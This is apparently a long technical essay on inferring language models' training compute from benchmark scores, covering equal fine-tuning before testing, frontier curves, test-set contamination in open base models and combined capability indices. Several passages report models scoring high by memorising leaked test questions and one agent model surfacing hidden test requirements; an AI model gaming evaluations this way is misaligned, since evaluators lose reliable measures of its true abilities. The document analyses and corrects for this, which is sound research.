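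Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, argue that scores after equal fine-tuning measure a model's "potential" rather than its performance out of the box. They fine-tuned 61 models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, separately for each of 24 benchmarks. Before fine-tuning, the average Kendall's τ, a measure of how far two rankings agree, was 0.52 between two benchmarks. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. After fine-tuning, the average τ was 0.76, which corresponds to the same order for about 88% of pairs.

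Intensive fine-tuning seems to bring out differences that were already there, rather than create this agreement by making all the models alike. Guanhua Zhang and colleagues found that base models' prediction loss before any fine-tuning was a good guide to their benchmark scores afterwards. In the original experiment, compute also accounted for nearly all the variation in MMLU scores after fine-tuning, with an R² of 0.99, which would be hard to explain if the extra training had erased what the models learned in pretraining.

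Fine-tuning all the models first would also make MMLU more useful for estimating compute. Without it, an older model that scores at chance could have used any amount up to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, scores begin to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which extends the useful range downwards by a factor of 23. A straight line also fits the older models better, with R² rising from 0.63 to 0.95. But fine-tuning requires access to a model's weights, and companies that keep their training compute secret usually keep the weights secret too.

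The gap did not close on every test. It fell from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on MATH Level 5. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect the practice material was a poor match, because MMLU-Pro questions have ten options and the practice questions mostly had four. When they cut MMLU-Pro down to four options, fine-tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 to 1.6 points, which was no longer significant. The experiment can't rule out that newer models had also learned something that a short course of fine-tuning can't supply.

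Equal scores at equal compute can also hide progress. Many newer models are small for the amount of text they trained on, which the Chinchilla rule treats as an inefficient use of training compute. Llama 3-8B still roughly matched Llama 2-70B, with 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP against 8.4 × 10²³. Since its balance of model size and training data was worse, it must have gained efficiency in some other way. It also takes much less compute to run.

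In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. A compute estimate based on such scores would partly reflect the tester's choice of fine-tuning data.

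Their alternative needs no separate training set. First, reinforcement learning on a single problem with a known answer teaches the model the format. Then the model answers each benchmark question many times, and training rewards the answers that match its most common one. The model practises on the test questions in this stage, but without seeing the correct answers. To check that this did not distort the scores, Wang and Heckel trained models on one half of MATH500 and tested them on the other. Accuracy on the two halves was almost identical.

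Other groups had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B further to improve its reasoning. In published results, these versions scored 27 points higher on average than the original. After the original and these versions all received the two-stage training, the gap almost disappeared. For one 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap on MATH500 shrank from 49 points to under 6, mainly because the original model's score rose from 0.6% to 40.5%.

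The evidence is a little weaker than these figures suggest. The scores before alignment came from the original papers, so differences in testing conditions may have added to the gaps. Wang and Heckel also limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which could lower the scores of models that reason at length. Even so, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which were trained on the written reasoning of a much stronger model, kept a consistent lead. At least some post-training therefore adds ability that remains after equal preparation, so correcting for all post-training would remove real differences along with the artifacts.

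Developers would also face different incentives if every model received the same preparation. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) models benchmarking as a game between developers. With current benchmarks, the game has no Nash equilibrium, so whatever strategies the developers choose, at least one of them could gain by changing its own. If the tester fine-tunes every model first, the game has exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and that equilibrium ranks the models by their underlying quality.

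### Curves through the best-performing models

Another way to deal with unequal preparation is to compare a model only with the best-prepared ones. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues did roughly this in their study of prescriptive scaling, where they fitted an upper boundary to the scores of about 7,000 models. Most of these were open models fine-tuned by various developers. Each point shows a model's benchmark score and the pretraining compute of its base model, excluding any compute spent on post-training.

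To place the curve at the 98th percentile, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues minimised a smoothed version of the "pinball loss":

ρ(d) = max(0.98d, −0.02d)

where d is a model's score minus the value of the curve at its compute. A model one point above the curve adds 49 times as much to the loss as a model one point below it, so the fit moves up until only about 2% of the models remain above.

They chose a high percentile for practical reasons. A curve through the average scores drops whenever people upload many poor fine-tunes. A curve through the highest scores tends to rise as more models are tested, even if training methods stay the same, and a single outlier can move it. For example, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best version of the same base model scored 8%.

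The upper curve shows roughly the minimum pretraining compute that the best current recipes need to reach a given score. A typical model needs more. Suppose the scores of models with the same compute are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. The upper curve, at the 98th percentile, is then about 10 points above the average. If scores rise by 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute, as they do on GPQA Diamond, the upper curve reaches a given score with about one-seventh of the compute that the average curve requires.

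At 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper curve is at 54% on MATH Level 5 and 56% on MMLU-Pro. A new model that scores 56% on MMLU-Pro therefore probably used at least 10²⁴ FLOP, if its developer's methods were no better than the best in the dataset. This minimum is approximate because the curve is drawn to leave 2% of the models above it, and it overestimates the compute those models used. A company with an unusually good pretraining recipe could have all its models above the curve.

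Whether a model has had post-training also matters. Base models score close to the upper curve for fine-tuned models on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, which tests instruction following. Compute estimates based on those two scores would be much too low.

### How the upper curves moved

Hanlin Zhang and colleagues checked the curves by fitting them to models from one period and testing them on models from the next, using four periods that ended in March 2025. On MMLU-Pro, GPQA and the reasoning tests BBH and MuSR, the share of new models under the old curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, too many new models scored above the curve, at least at first. When the team tested 2,400 more models, some from as late as March 2026, maths was again the main exception, and the progress was mostly among models with large amounts of compute.

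Good coverage does not by itself show that a curve can be inverted to estimate compute reliably. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-curves' coverage was off by 2.2 percentage points in the following period. Coverage for a flat line that ignored compute was off by 3.6 points, even though a flat line can't be used to estimate compute from a score.

A separate fit describes the best scores as a function of parameter count and date. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the attainable score rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the start and end of the data. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues conclude that knowledge still depends heavily on model size, while small models have come close to the top of the maths benchmark.

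These figures are endpoints of a fitted trend, and they hold model size constant, not compute. Developers now train models of about this size on more text, which takes more compute. LLaMA-13B was trained on 1 trillion tokens, using 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, and Qwen1.5-14B, a year later, on 4 trillion, using 3.4 × 10²³. This helps explain why the attainable MMLU-Pro score for a 13-billion-parameter model more than tripled, while the score attainable with a given amount of compute barely changed from one period to the next.

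A curve fitted to older models can give absurd size estimates for newer ones. In the fit for MATH Level 5, increasing size helped early models only slightly, so going from 3% to 94% with early methods would have taken a model at least ten billion times larger. On MMLU-Pro, the early effect of size rounds to zero, so no increase in size would have been enough. In both cases the improvement came from better methods and more data, but a curve based on size alone can only account for it with an enormous model.

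### When a score has more than one inverse

Estimating compute from a benchmark score gives a single answer only if scores always rise with compute. Among base models, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues often found that a model trained with more compute scored lower than one trained with less. Differences in training data and in how well each model handles the test format are likely reasons.

Suppose four base models, trained with 10²², 10²³, 3 × 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, score 40%, 46%, 43% and 50%. A line joining these points crosses 45% three times, at about 7 × 10²², 1.4 × 10²³ and 4 × 10²³ FLOP. A score of 45% is therefore consistent with all three amounts, and the largest is about six times the smallest. A fitted sigmoid gives a single answer because it always rises, but the ambiguity remains as scatter around the curve.

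The best scores among fine-tuned models rise with compute much more consistently, so it is easier to estimate compute from them. But they can also stop rising. On an older leaderboard that included GSM8K, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues found that by the third of four periods, the best scores improved little or not at all with extra compute on every benchmark except MMLU. A high GSM8K score from that period could come from a model trained with almost any amount of compute in the dataset.

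## Leaked test questions in open base models

A model can also get a high score by remembering the test. This can happen when its training data contains the benchmark's questions or answers, which is called contamination. A memorised answer may help with only one question, whereas training on the test task teaches a skill that carries over to similar questions. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) considers contamination likely even when developers act in good faith.

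### Four base models and 20 benchmarks

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, published by researchers at Xinxu AI and GAIR in November 2026, studies four open base models: Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base. All four are mixture-of-experts models with 13 to 21 billion active parameters, according to the Chinese technology news report *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (智东西, 2026).

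The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. A base model normally continues with more questions in the same format. Some of these models wrote other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers, although none of that text was in the prompt. ERNIE reproduced four consecutive problems, including the original typo "examble", from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks.

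The study counts a question as leaked only if the model writes out the full question, any options or context, and the reference answer. Capitals and spacing can differ, but paraphrases don't count. By this rule, ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval questions and 80.1% of GSM8K questions, but none from MATH-500. On HumanEval, MiMo reproduced 73.8%, DeepSeek 9.1% and Hy3 6.7%.

To see how much leaks had raised the scores, the researchers marked every leaked question wrong and kept the total number of questions the same. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, this lowered Hy3's score by 1.3 points, DeepSeek's by 1.5 and MiMo's by 5.0. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which took it from first place to last.

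WinoGrande accounts for about a third of DeepSeek's small drop in average score. Its questions come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that sees one question can write the other without having trained on it. The researchers therefore don't treat these matches as evidence of leakage, but they still deduct them from the average.

Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) gives 14 billion active parameters and 33.5 trillion training tokens, so the 6ND formula yields an estimate of 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for ERNIE's training compute. Its HumanEval scores can't provide a comparable estimate. The original score of 100% doesn't correspond to a finite amount of compute on any S-curve. The corrected score of 3.66% would suggest a model that can hardly program. On a curve with a floor of 0, a ceiling of 100% and a steepness of one logit per decade, that score corresponds to about 1/1,900 of the compute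 at which models solve half the problems.

The 3.66% consists of the six problems that did not leak, and ERNIE solved all six. Six problems are too few to estimate its programming ability, since a model with a true success rate of 54% would solve all six about once in 40 attempts.

### How leakage changes a score

Suppose that a share l of the questions leaked and that the model answers a share r of those correctly, which is its recall rate. On the remaining questions it has its ordinary accuracy, A. Then

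observed score = (1 − l)A + l·r

If A = 0.60, l = 0.2 and r = 1, the observed score is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 = 0.68. On the curve used for the 198-question example, 60% is the midpoint, and 68% corresponds to ln(0.43/0.27)/0.686 = 0.68 decades more compute, so leakage raises the model's implied compute almost fivefold.

The gain in score is l(r − A), so models with lower true accuracy A gain more points. With the same leak, a model with a true accuracy of 30% would score 44%, and its implied compute would rise about 200-fold. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would gain only 2 points, but its implied compute would still rise sixfold because the curve of score against compute is so flat there.

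*BenchChecker* (2026) found a similar pattern in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes. Excluding contaminated tasks lowered the success rates of the top ten submissions by more than 20% in the 1–4 hour category and by less than 10% in the categories under an hour. The study infers that models rely more on memory as bugs get harder. That may be right, but the formula predicts larger relative drops on hard tasks even if models remember easy and hard tasks equally often.

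The recall rate is often below 1. For example, the published scores imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 76% of the leaked questions in GPQA-Main and about 50% of the others. Leaked questions make up 34.6% of that test, so the formula gives 0.654 × 0.50 + 0.346 × 0.76 = 0.59, which matches ERNIE's reported score of 59%. If GPQA-Main followed the example curve, the rise from 50% to 59% would increase implied compute about sixfold.

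Recall also depends on how often the model saw the test and how the tester runs the model. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Accuracy stayed near the baseline with ten copies or fewer and jumped at around 100. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 cut the accuracy of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but also roughly halved the accuracy of models with little or no contamination.

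Additional fresh text weakened the effect in those experiments. ERNIE trained on about 2,400 tokens per active parameter, compared with 20 in the basic version of the experiment, yet it evidently still remembered the tests. The largest experimental model had only 344 million parameters, so it is a poor guide to how much a model of ERNIE's size can remember.

Contamination during fine-tuning can raise benchmark scores with very little training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares copies of a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on different data. One copy was trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six benchmarks, 13,735 samples in all. It scored 10.8 points higher on average than a copy trained on 15,000 clean examples. It also beat a copy trained on 1.2 million clean examples on GPQA Diamond and the Minerva maths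 problems, though the larger dataset gave the higher average.

### Zero credit as a lower bound

Marking every leaked question wrong sets r to 0, which leaves a score of (1 − l)A. Without the leak, the model would still have answered some of those questions correctly, so its clean score would be higher. The corrected score is therefore a lower bound on the clean score if the list of leaks is complete.

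Dividing the corrected score by (1 − l) gives the accuracy on the questions that did not count as leaked. For ERNIE, the results are very different from the zero-credit scores:

| Benchmark | Share leaked | Original score | Zero-credit score | Accuracy on the other questions | Best original score among the other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% (six questions) | 98.8% |
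| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% | 95.8% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86–87% | 85.3% |
| GPQA-Main | 34.6% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50% | 50.9% |
| MMLU | 6.9% | 86.9% | 80.6% | 87% | 84.7% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 74.6% | 74.6% | 75% | 69.2% |

ERNIE's accuracy on MMLU is about the same when leaked questions are excluded, so the leaks barely raised its score. Giving no credit for those questions still lowers the score by more than 6 points. Across all 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's accuracy with leaked questions excluded averages about 84%, compared with about 80% for Hy3 and MiMo and 78% for DeepSeek. ERNIE ranks first by this measure, so its fall to last place depends on giving no credit for leaked questions.

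ERNIE may still have memorised some of the other questions, so its clean score on GSM8K could be anywhere from 17% to about 87%, although 17% seems implausible for a model that scores 75% on the harder MATH-500. On GPQA-Main, the gap between 33% and 50% corresponds to about 150 times as much compute on the example curve.

### Leaks that strict matching misses

The choice of matching rule can make a large difference on HumanEval+, which has the same questions as HumanEval but more thorough tests and, often, different reference programs. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the questions, but it reproduced both the full question and the matching program for only 6.1%. Its score of 84.8% therefore falls to 78.7% under the strict rule, and to 1.2% if reproducing the question is enough. Assuming a floor of 0%, a ceiling of 100% and a slope of one logit per tenfold increase in compute, the choice of rule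 changes implied compute by more than five orders of magnitude.

If reproducing the question is enough to count it as leaked on every benchmark, ERNIE's average drops to 60.9 instead of 68.55. MiMo's drops to 71.1, Hy3's to 76.4 and DeepSeek's to 74.5. The looser rule catches more leaks, but a model may have seen a question online without seeing its answer.

Finding no match is weaker evidence than finding one. The researchers limited each continuation to 256 tokens on MMLU, enough for only a few short questions, compared with 4,096 on GPQA-Main. The MATH-500 result also calls for some caution because the benchmark contains only a tenth of the MATH test set. A model that had memorised the full set in order would mostly write out problems outside MATH-500, which would not count as matches.

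### Scores above the ceiling

Suppose the example curve's ceiling is 95% because 5% of the answers in the key are wrong. A model that has memorised the key gets credit for repeating its wrong answers. If a fifth of the questions leaked at random, a model that remembers all their answers and answers the rest correctly scores 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 = 96%, which is above the ceiling.

No amount of compute on the example curve corresponds to a score of 96%. Sampling error could explain such a score on a 198-question test, where the standard error near the ceiling is about 1.5 points. On a test as long as MMLU, the standard error is less than 0.2 points, so a score one point above a well-established ceiling would be good evidence of contamination.

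Faulty coding tests can have the same effect. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives flawed tests and leakage into training data as the two reasons for dropping the benchmark. A test that is too narrow can reject a correct program, but a model that remembers the expected solution will pass.

Hidden requirements also limit the score a model can reliably reach without having seen the tests, because it can meet them only by guessing or luck. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, asks for a harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale without giving vocal ranges. When the GAIR researchers had Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from Moonshot, list its instructions, it named all four ranges checked by the hidden tests. An automatic judge also flagged possible hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro's normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one task for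 its predecessor, Kimi K3.

Contamination can also push a model's prediction loss below the range of a curve fitted to clean models. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve of loss on the MATH test set against compute. With clean training data, the fitted loss levelled off at 3.594 as compute increased. Nearly all the models trained on even one copy of the test set had a lower loss, so no amount of compute on the clean curve would match them. A single copy had little effect on accuracy, which suggests that contamination can ruin a loss-based compute estimate well before it noticeably affects scores.

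### Contaminated calibration models

When the calibration models are contaminated, the reference curve is too high, and a clean model appears to have had less training than it did. Suppose a fifth of the questions leaked to every calibration model and the models memorized all the answers. The example curve's floor then rises from 25% to 40%, and its ceiling from 95% to 96%. A clean model that scores 60% is matched to calibration models whose true accuracy is (0.60 − 0.20)/0.80 = 50%, so its implied compute is about one-seventh of the correct figure. A clean model that scores 35% is below the new floor, so no amount of compute on the curve matches its score.

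If the new model has the same leak as the calibration models, the two errors cancel out. But contamination is rarely uniform. If it is worse in the calibration models with the most compute, the fitted curve is also too steep, and using it to estimate compute understates the differences between models.

Open base models are attractive for calibration because their developers often publish the parameter and token counts. Baidu recommends ERNIE as "a clean research baseline", meaning it has had no post-training. Including its 100% on HumanEval would raise the fitted curve near 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model trained with the same compute but without the leaked questions would then appear to have used much less.

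### Fresh questions, corrected scores and dropped tasks

New questions are the most direct remedy. The coding benchmark DeepSWE was an attempt to provide them. According to Epoch AI, its creators wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never added them to the public projects they are based on. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks. In the GAIR researchers' replication, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

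These drops may reflect overfitting to the original tasks, but the altered tasks could also be harder. Testing a model known not to have trained on the original tasks would help separate the two explanations. The difference between the models' drops is 2.5 points, well within sampling error for 89 tasks with two attempts each. Compute estimates from MaxxBench would need a new reference curve.

Rewording questions takes less work than writing new ones but is less reliable. In Schaeffer and colleagues' small models, the gain from contamination disappeared when the wording or the numbers changed. In larger models, the gain can survive rewording. *CleanScore* (2026) cites an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model trained on reworded or translated test questions matched far larger models. The paper also describes a check that compares accuracy on original and paraphrased questions. The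 gap, measured against a clean base model, was 18.7 points for a model trained on the test set but −9.1 points for one trained on the paraphrases, so the check would miss the second model's contamination.

*CleanScore* describes another study, which tested twenty ways of updating benchmarks on five test sets and ten models. None of the methods that preserved the questions' meaning made the benchmarks significantly more resistant to contamination than the originals across all five test sets.

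If new questions aren't available, an analyst can exclude leaked questions instead of marking them wrong. The analyst should then compute both the new model's score and the reference curve on the remaining questions, because these may be easier or harder than the full set. This works for GPQA-Main, where 293 questions remain for ERNIE, but not for HumanEval, where only six remain.

A benchmark as badly affected as HumanEval is better left out. SuperGPQA is more useful evidence for ERNIE because fewer than 0.1% of the benchmark's questions leaked. ERNIE scores 55.9% on it, close to Hy3's 56.9%. But leaving out benchmarks reduces the evidence and can change the balance of skills tested. Without HumanEval, GSM8K and OpenBookQA, for instance, programming and basic arithmetic carry less weight.

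Most of these corrections require information that outsiders don't have. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes five types of contamination. A private test set addresses only one of them, and none of the developer documents the paper reviews covers all five. The continuation test also requires access to the base model.

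## Combining benchmarks before converting to compute

Epoch AI's imputation method inverts each benchmark's curve separately and takes the median of the compute estimates. The alternative is to combine the scores into one measure of capability, then convert that measure to compute. The order makes little difference when all the scores are in the steep middle of their curves. It matters more when some are near a floor or ceiling, where a separate inversion can be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

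### Llama-2-equivalent FLOPs

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval. They mainly wanted to predict how models would perform on other tasks. To make the results easier to interpret, they also estimated how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match each model, which they call the model's Llama-2-equivalent FLOPs. This is a form of effective compute, with Llama 2 as the reference recipe.

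The calculation has four steps:

1. Combine the scores. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the eight scores that varies most between models. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component explains nearly 80% of the variation and the top three about 97%. The first is close to an overall average, the second emphasises maths and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming.
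2. Weight the components for a target task. A regression across models predicts the logit of accuracy on that task from the three components S₁, S₂ and S₃: P = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α.
3. Fit a line to the reference family. Within a family, the components rise roughly in proportion to log compute (for the first component, R² is above 0.9). The Llama 2 models therefore give P = w log₁₀ C + b.
4. Solve for compute. Any model with a known P gets log₁₀ C = (P − b)/w, even if its developer has never disclosed its compute.

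Each component is a weighted sum of scores, so P is one too. For GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, the published formula is

P = 5.03 MMLU + 2.04 ARC − 0.10 HellaSwag + 0.96 WinoGrande + 1.75 TruthfulQA − 2.39 XWinograd + 2.58 HumanEval − 4.77

with scores between 0 and 1. GSM8K itself is left out, because predicting a test from its own score would be trivial. Qwen1.5-72B scores 0.772 on MMLU, 0.451 on HumanEval and so on, which gives P = 1.40 and a predicted GSM8K accuracy of 80%. The Llama 2 line is P = 2.04 log₁₀ C − 5.53, with C in units of 10²¹ FLOP. Solving it gives log₁₀ C = 3.40, or 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Alibaba actually used about 1.3 × 10²⁴, so by this measure its recipe was about twice as efficient as Meta's.

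Combining benchmarks widens the range of compute over which scores are useful. In Meta's older OPT family, compute rises about 500-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but MMLU stays close to the guessing rate of 25%. HellaSwag rises from 31% to 76% over the same range, so a combined measure can still distinguish the models. Ruan and colleagues found that their first component separates models across at least five orders of magnitude of compute.

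Combining benchmarks before converting to compute also reduces sampling error, though no more than averaging separate compute estimates would. If each of the seven scores in the GSM8K formula had a standard error of 3.5 points, the 95% interval for compute would extend a factor of 1.7 in each direction. A single score of 60% with the same standard error gave a factor of 3.7 on the worked curve for GPQA Diamond. Converting seven such mid-range scores separately and averaging the estimates would give a factor of 1.6.

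### The choice of reference family and task

The analysis uses only three Llama 2 models as its reference family. They have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and their training compute spans one order of magnitude, from 8.4 × 10²² to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose the models scatter around the true line by the equivalent of 0.05 decades of compute. If an analyst knew the size of this scatter in advance, the line would add an uncertainty of only a factor of 1.4 to the estimate for Qwen1.5-72B. If the analyst has to estimate the scatter from the same three models, the 95% interval widens to about a factor of ten in each direction, because a line fitted to three points leaves only one degree of freedom.

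Ruan and colleagues found in a separate test that extrapolating accurately from a single family usually takes at least five models. Even then, the Qwen1.5 and OPT families each gave accurate predictions on one of the two tasks tried and poor ones on the other.

Many of the models people want to compare are stronger than the largest Llama 2 model, so their estimates depend on extending the line beyond it. GPT-4 is an extreme case. On AgentBench, a test of models acting as agents, the published formula with the Llama 2 chat models as reference puts GPT-4's training compute between 0.9 × 10²⁶ and 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on its GSM8K score. That is more than 100 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model and at least four times Epoch AI's estimate of what OpenAI used.

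Meta trained all the Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens, so extending their line means adding parameters without adding text. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the hypothetical Llama 2 model would have about 8 trillion parameters and a quarter of a token of training text per parameter, compared with about 20 tokens under the Chinchilla rule. No developer would train such a model, and it would probably fall well below the straight line.

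The estimates depend on the reference family. Fitting a line to the seven Qwen1.5 models, with the same GSM8K formula, puts Llama 2-70B at 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what Meta used. The two families' lines also have different slopes, so switching families doesn't change every estimate by the same factor. The gap between Llama 2-7B and Qwen1.5-72B is 31-fold in Llama 2 compute and 80-fold in Qwen1.5 compute. A statement such as "this model represents 30 times more effective compute" therefore needs to name its reference family.

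The estimate also depends on the target task, because each task gives the benchmarks different weights. The table applies three of the published formulas to four models:

| Model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Equivalent for GSM8K | Equivalent for BIG-Bench Hard | Equivalent for three-digit subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 8.2 × 10²³ | 8.0 × 10²³ | 8.0 × 10²³ |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
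| CodeLlama-34B | 5.1 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Phi-2 | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.2 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²² |

The formulas for GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, are the chain-of-thought versions. For the two general-purpose models, the three estimates agree to within a factor of 1.4. They differ by a factor of nearly 7 for CodeLlama, which had extra training on code. For Microsoft's Phi-2, which was trained partly on synthetic text, they differ by a factor of 15.

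Phi-2's low figure for subtraction comes mostly from XWinograd, a multilingual test of what pronouns refer to. The subtraction formula gives that test a weight of 34, so one percentage point on it changes the estimate by about 15%. Phi-2 scores 53%, barely better than guessing. There is no obvious reason why understanding pronouns in several languages should matter so much for subtraction, and the large weight may reflect which models happened to be in the data.

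### Bounded scores on a straight line

The method adds up raw scores without subtracting the guessing rate or converting them to logits, so one extra percentage point on MMLU always raises the GSM8K-based estimate by 6%, whether the score goes from 45% to 46% or from 94% to 95%. Noise near the ceiling is therefore not magnified as it is when an S-curve is inverted.

The drawback is that a sum of bounded scores is itself bounded. In the GSM8K version, a model with perfect scores on all seven benchmarks would get a Llama-2-equivalent compute of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and so would every better model. Inverting an S-curve gives infinity for a perfect score, which clearly shows that the test can no longer measure the model, whereas the linear formula gives an ordinary-looking number. The linear formula works for the models it was fitted to, but it would understate the progress of models that have saturated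 most of the eight benchmarks.

Ruan and colleagues centred the scores on their averages but did not rescale them, so benchmarks with more widely spread scores have more influence on the components. MMLU scores range from 24% to 79%, while scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, range only from 32% to 60%. In some model families, TruthfulQA scores fall as compute rises. The smallest Pythia model scores 48% and the largest 33%, so estimating their compute from a curve that assumes scores rise with compute would put them in the wrong order.

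These weaknesses matter less for the method's original purpose of predicting scores from other scores. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B. The predictions were mostly good, and better than those from training compute. Using Llama-2-equivalent FLOPs only relabels the horizontal axis of those predictions.

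### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no single test can measure progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many overlapping benchmarks into one scale. A model's score on a hard new benchmark can then be compared with an older model's score on an easy one, if enough models in between have been tested on both.

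Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula, which comes from item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different exams:

μ = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(M − D)))

Here μ is the expected score, M is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. This is the familiar S-curve, with capability in place of log compute. But nobody knows the horizontal positions beforehand, so the fit estimates M for every model and D and α for every benchmark at the same time.

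The formula needs scores that run from 0 to 1, so Epoch AI first rescales each benchmark to put random guessing at 0. Where it knows the error rate of the answer key, it also puts the highest achievable score at 1. The first version of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level maths problems, had errors in 43% of its main set, so a raw score of 40% becomes 70%. If a model has several results on one benchmark, for example at different levels of thinking effort, only the highest counts, according to Epoch's *Included benchmarks*. This captures the model's best performance, but it favours models tested in many settings, since one of the results may be high by luck.

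Real scores scatter around the expected ones. Epoch describes the scatter with a Beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1, and gives it a standard deviation of

SD = 2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

where σ is the noise of that benchmark at an expected score of 50%. The distribution can't produce scores of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch moves those to 0.001 and 0.999. A model enters the fit only if at least four of its rescaled scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Once it qualifies, all its scores count, including the extreme ones.

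The September 2026 results show why Epoch asks for several mid-range scores. GPT-5.2's index of 153.3 has a 90% interval 3.4 points wide, while LLaMA-7B's index of 96 has one 18 points wide. The interval for StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a weak model from 2023, is 39 points wide, from 33 to 72.

### How much an extreme score counts

A score is informative about capability if it would have been noticeably different for a slightly stronger or weaker model. The expected score changes with capability at the rate αμ(1 − μ). Dividing this by the standard deviation and squaring the result gives the approximate weight of a score in the fit:

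weight ≈ α²μ(1 − μ) / (4σ²)

The noise shrinks towards the ends of the curve, but the slope shrinks faster, so benchmarks there get less weight. A benchmark on which the model should score 95% gets about a fifth of the weight it would have at 50%, and one on which it should score 99% gets 4%. Under the full Beta distribution with σ = 0.1, the weights fall only to 27% and 17%, because a rise from 98% to 99% counts as halving the error rate.

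Epoch illustrates the effect of the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. WeirdML, which tests whether models can solve unusual machine learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. A model's score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. For a model near that difficulty, ARC-AGI gets about seven times the weight of WeirdML if the two are equally noisy.

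WeirdML becomes more useful for stronger models. Between 165 and 175 on the index, the expected score rises from 98.4% to 99.8% on ARC-AGI and from 83% to 91% on WeirdML. If errors in the score are larger than a point or so, only WeirdML can separate a model at 165 from one at 175.

Inverting each benchmark separately turns a perfect score, after it is moved to 0.999, into an estimate of 178 from ARC-AGI and 232 from WeirdML. Both estimates depend on the arbitrary cutoff. If Epoch had chosen 0.9999, ARC-AGI would give 189. In the joint fit, scores from harder benchmarks can determine the estimate, and the perfect scores mainly show that the model is well above 145.

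The data don't settle how quickly scores should level off near 0% and 100%, which is another reason not to rely on extreme scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers that developed this approach, also tried straight lines cut off at those limits. They fitted about as well as S-curves, with an R² of 0.868 compared with 0.864.

### Scores at the frontier

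The index has no natural unit, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and every other model's uncertainty interval describes its position relative to them.
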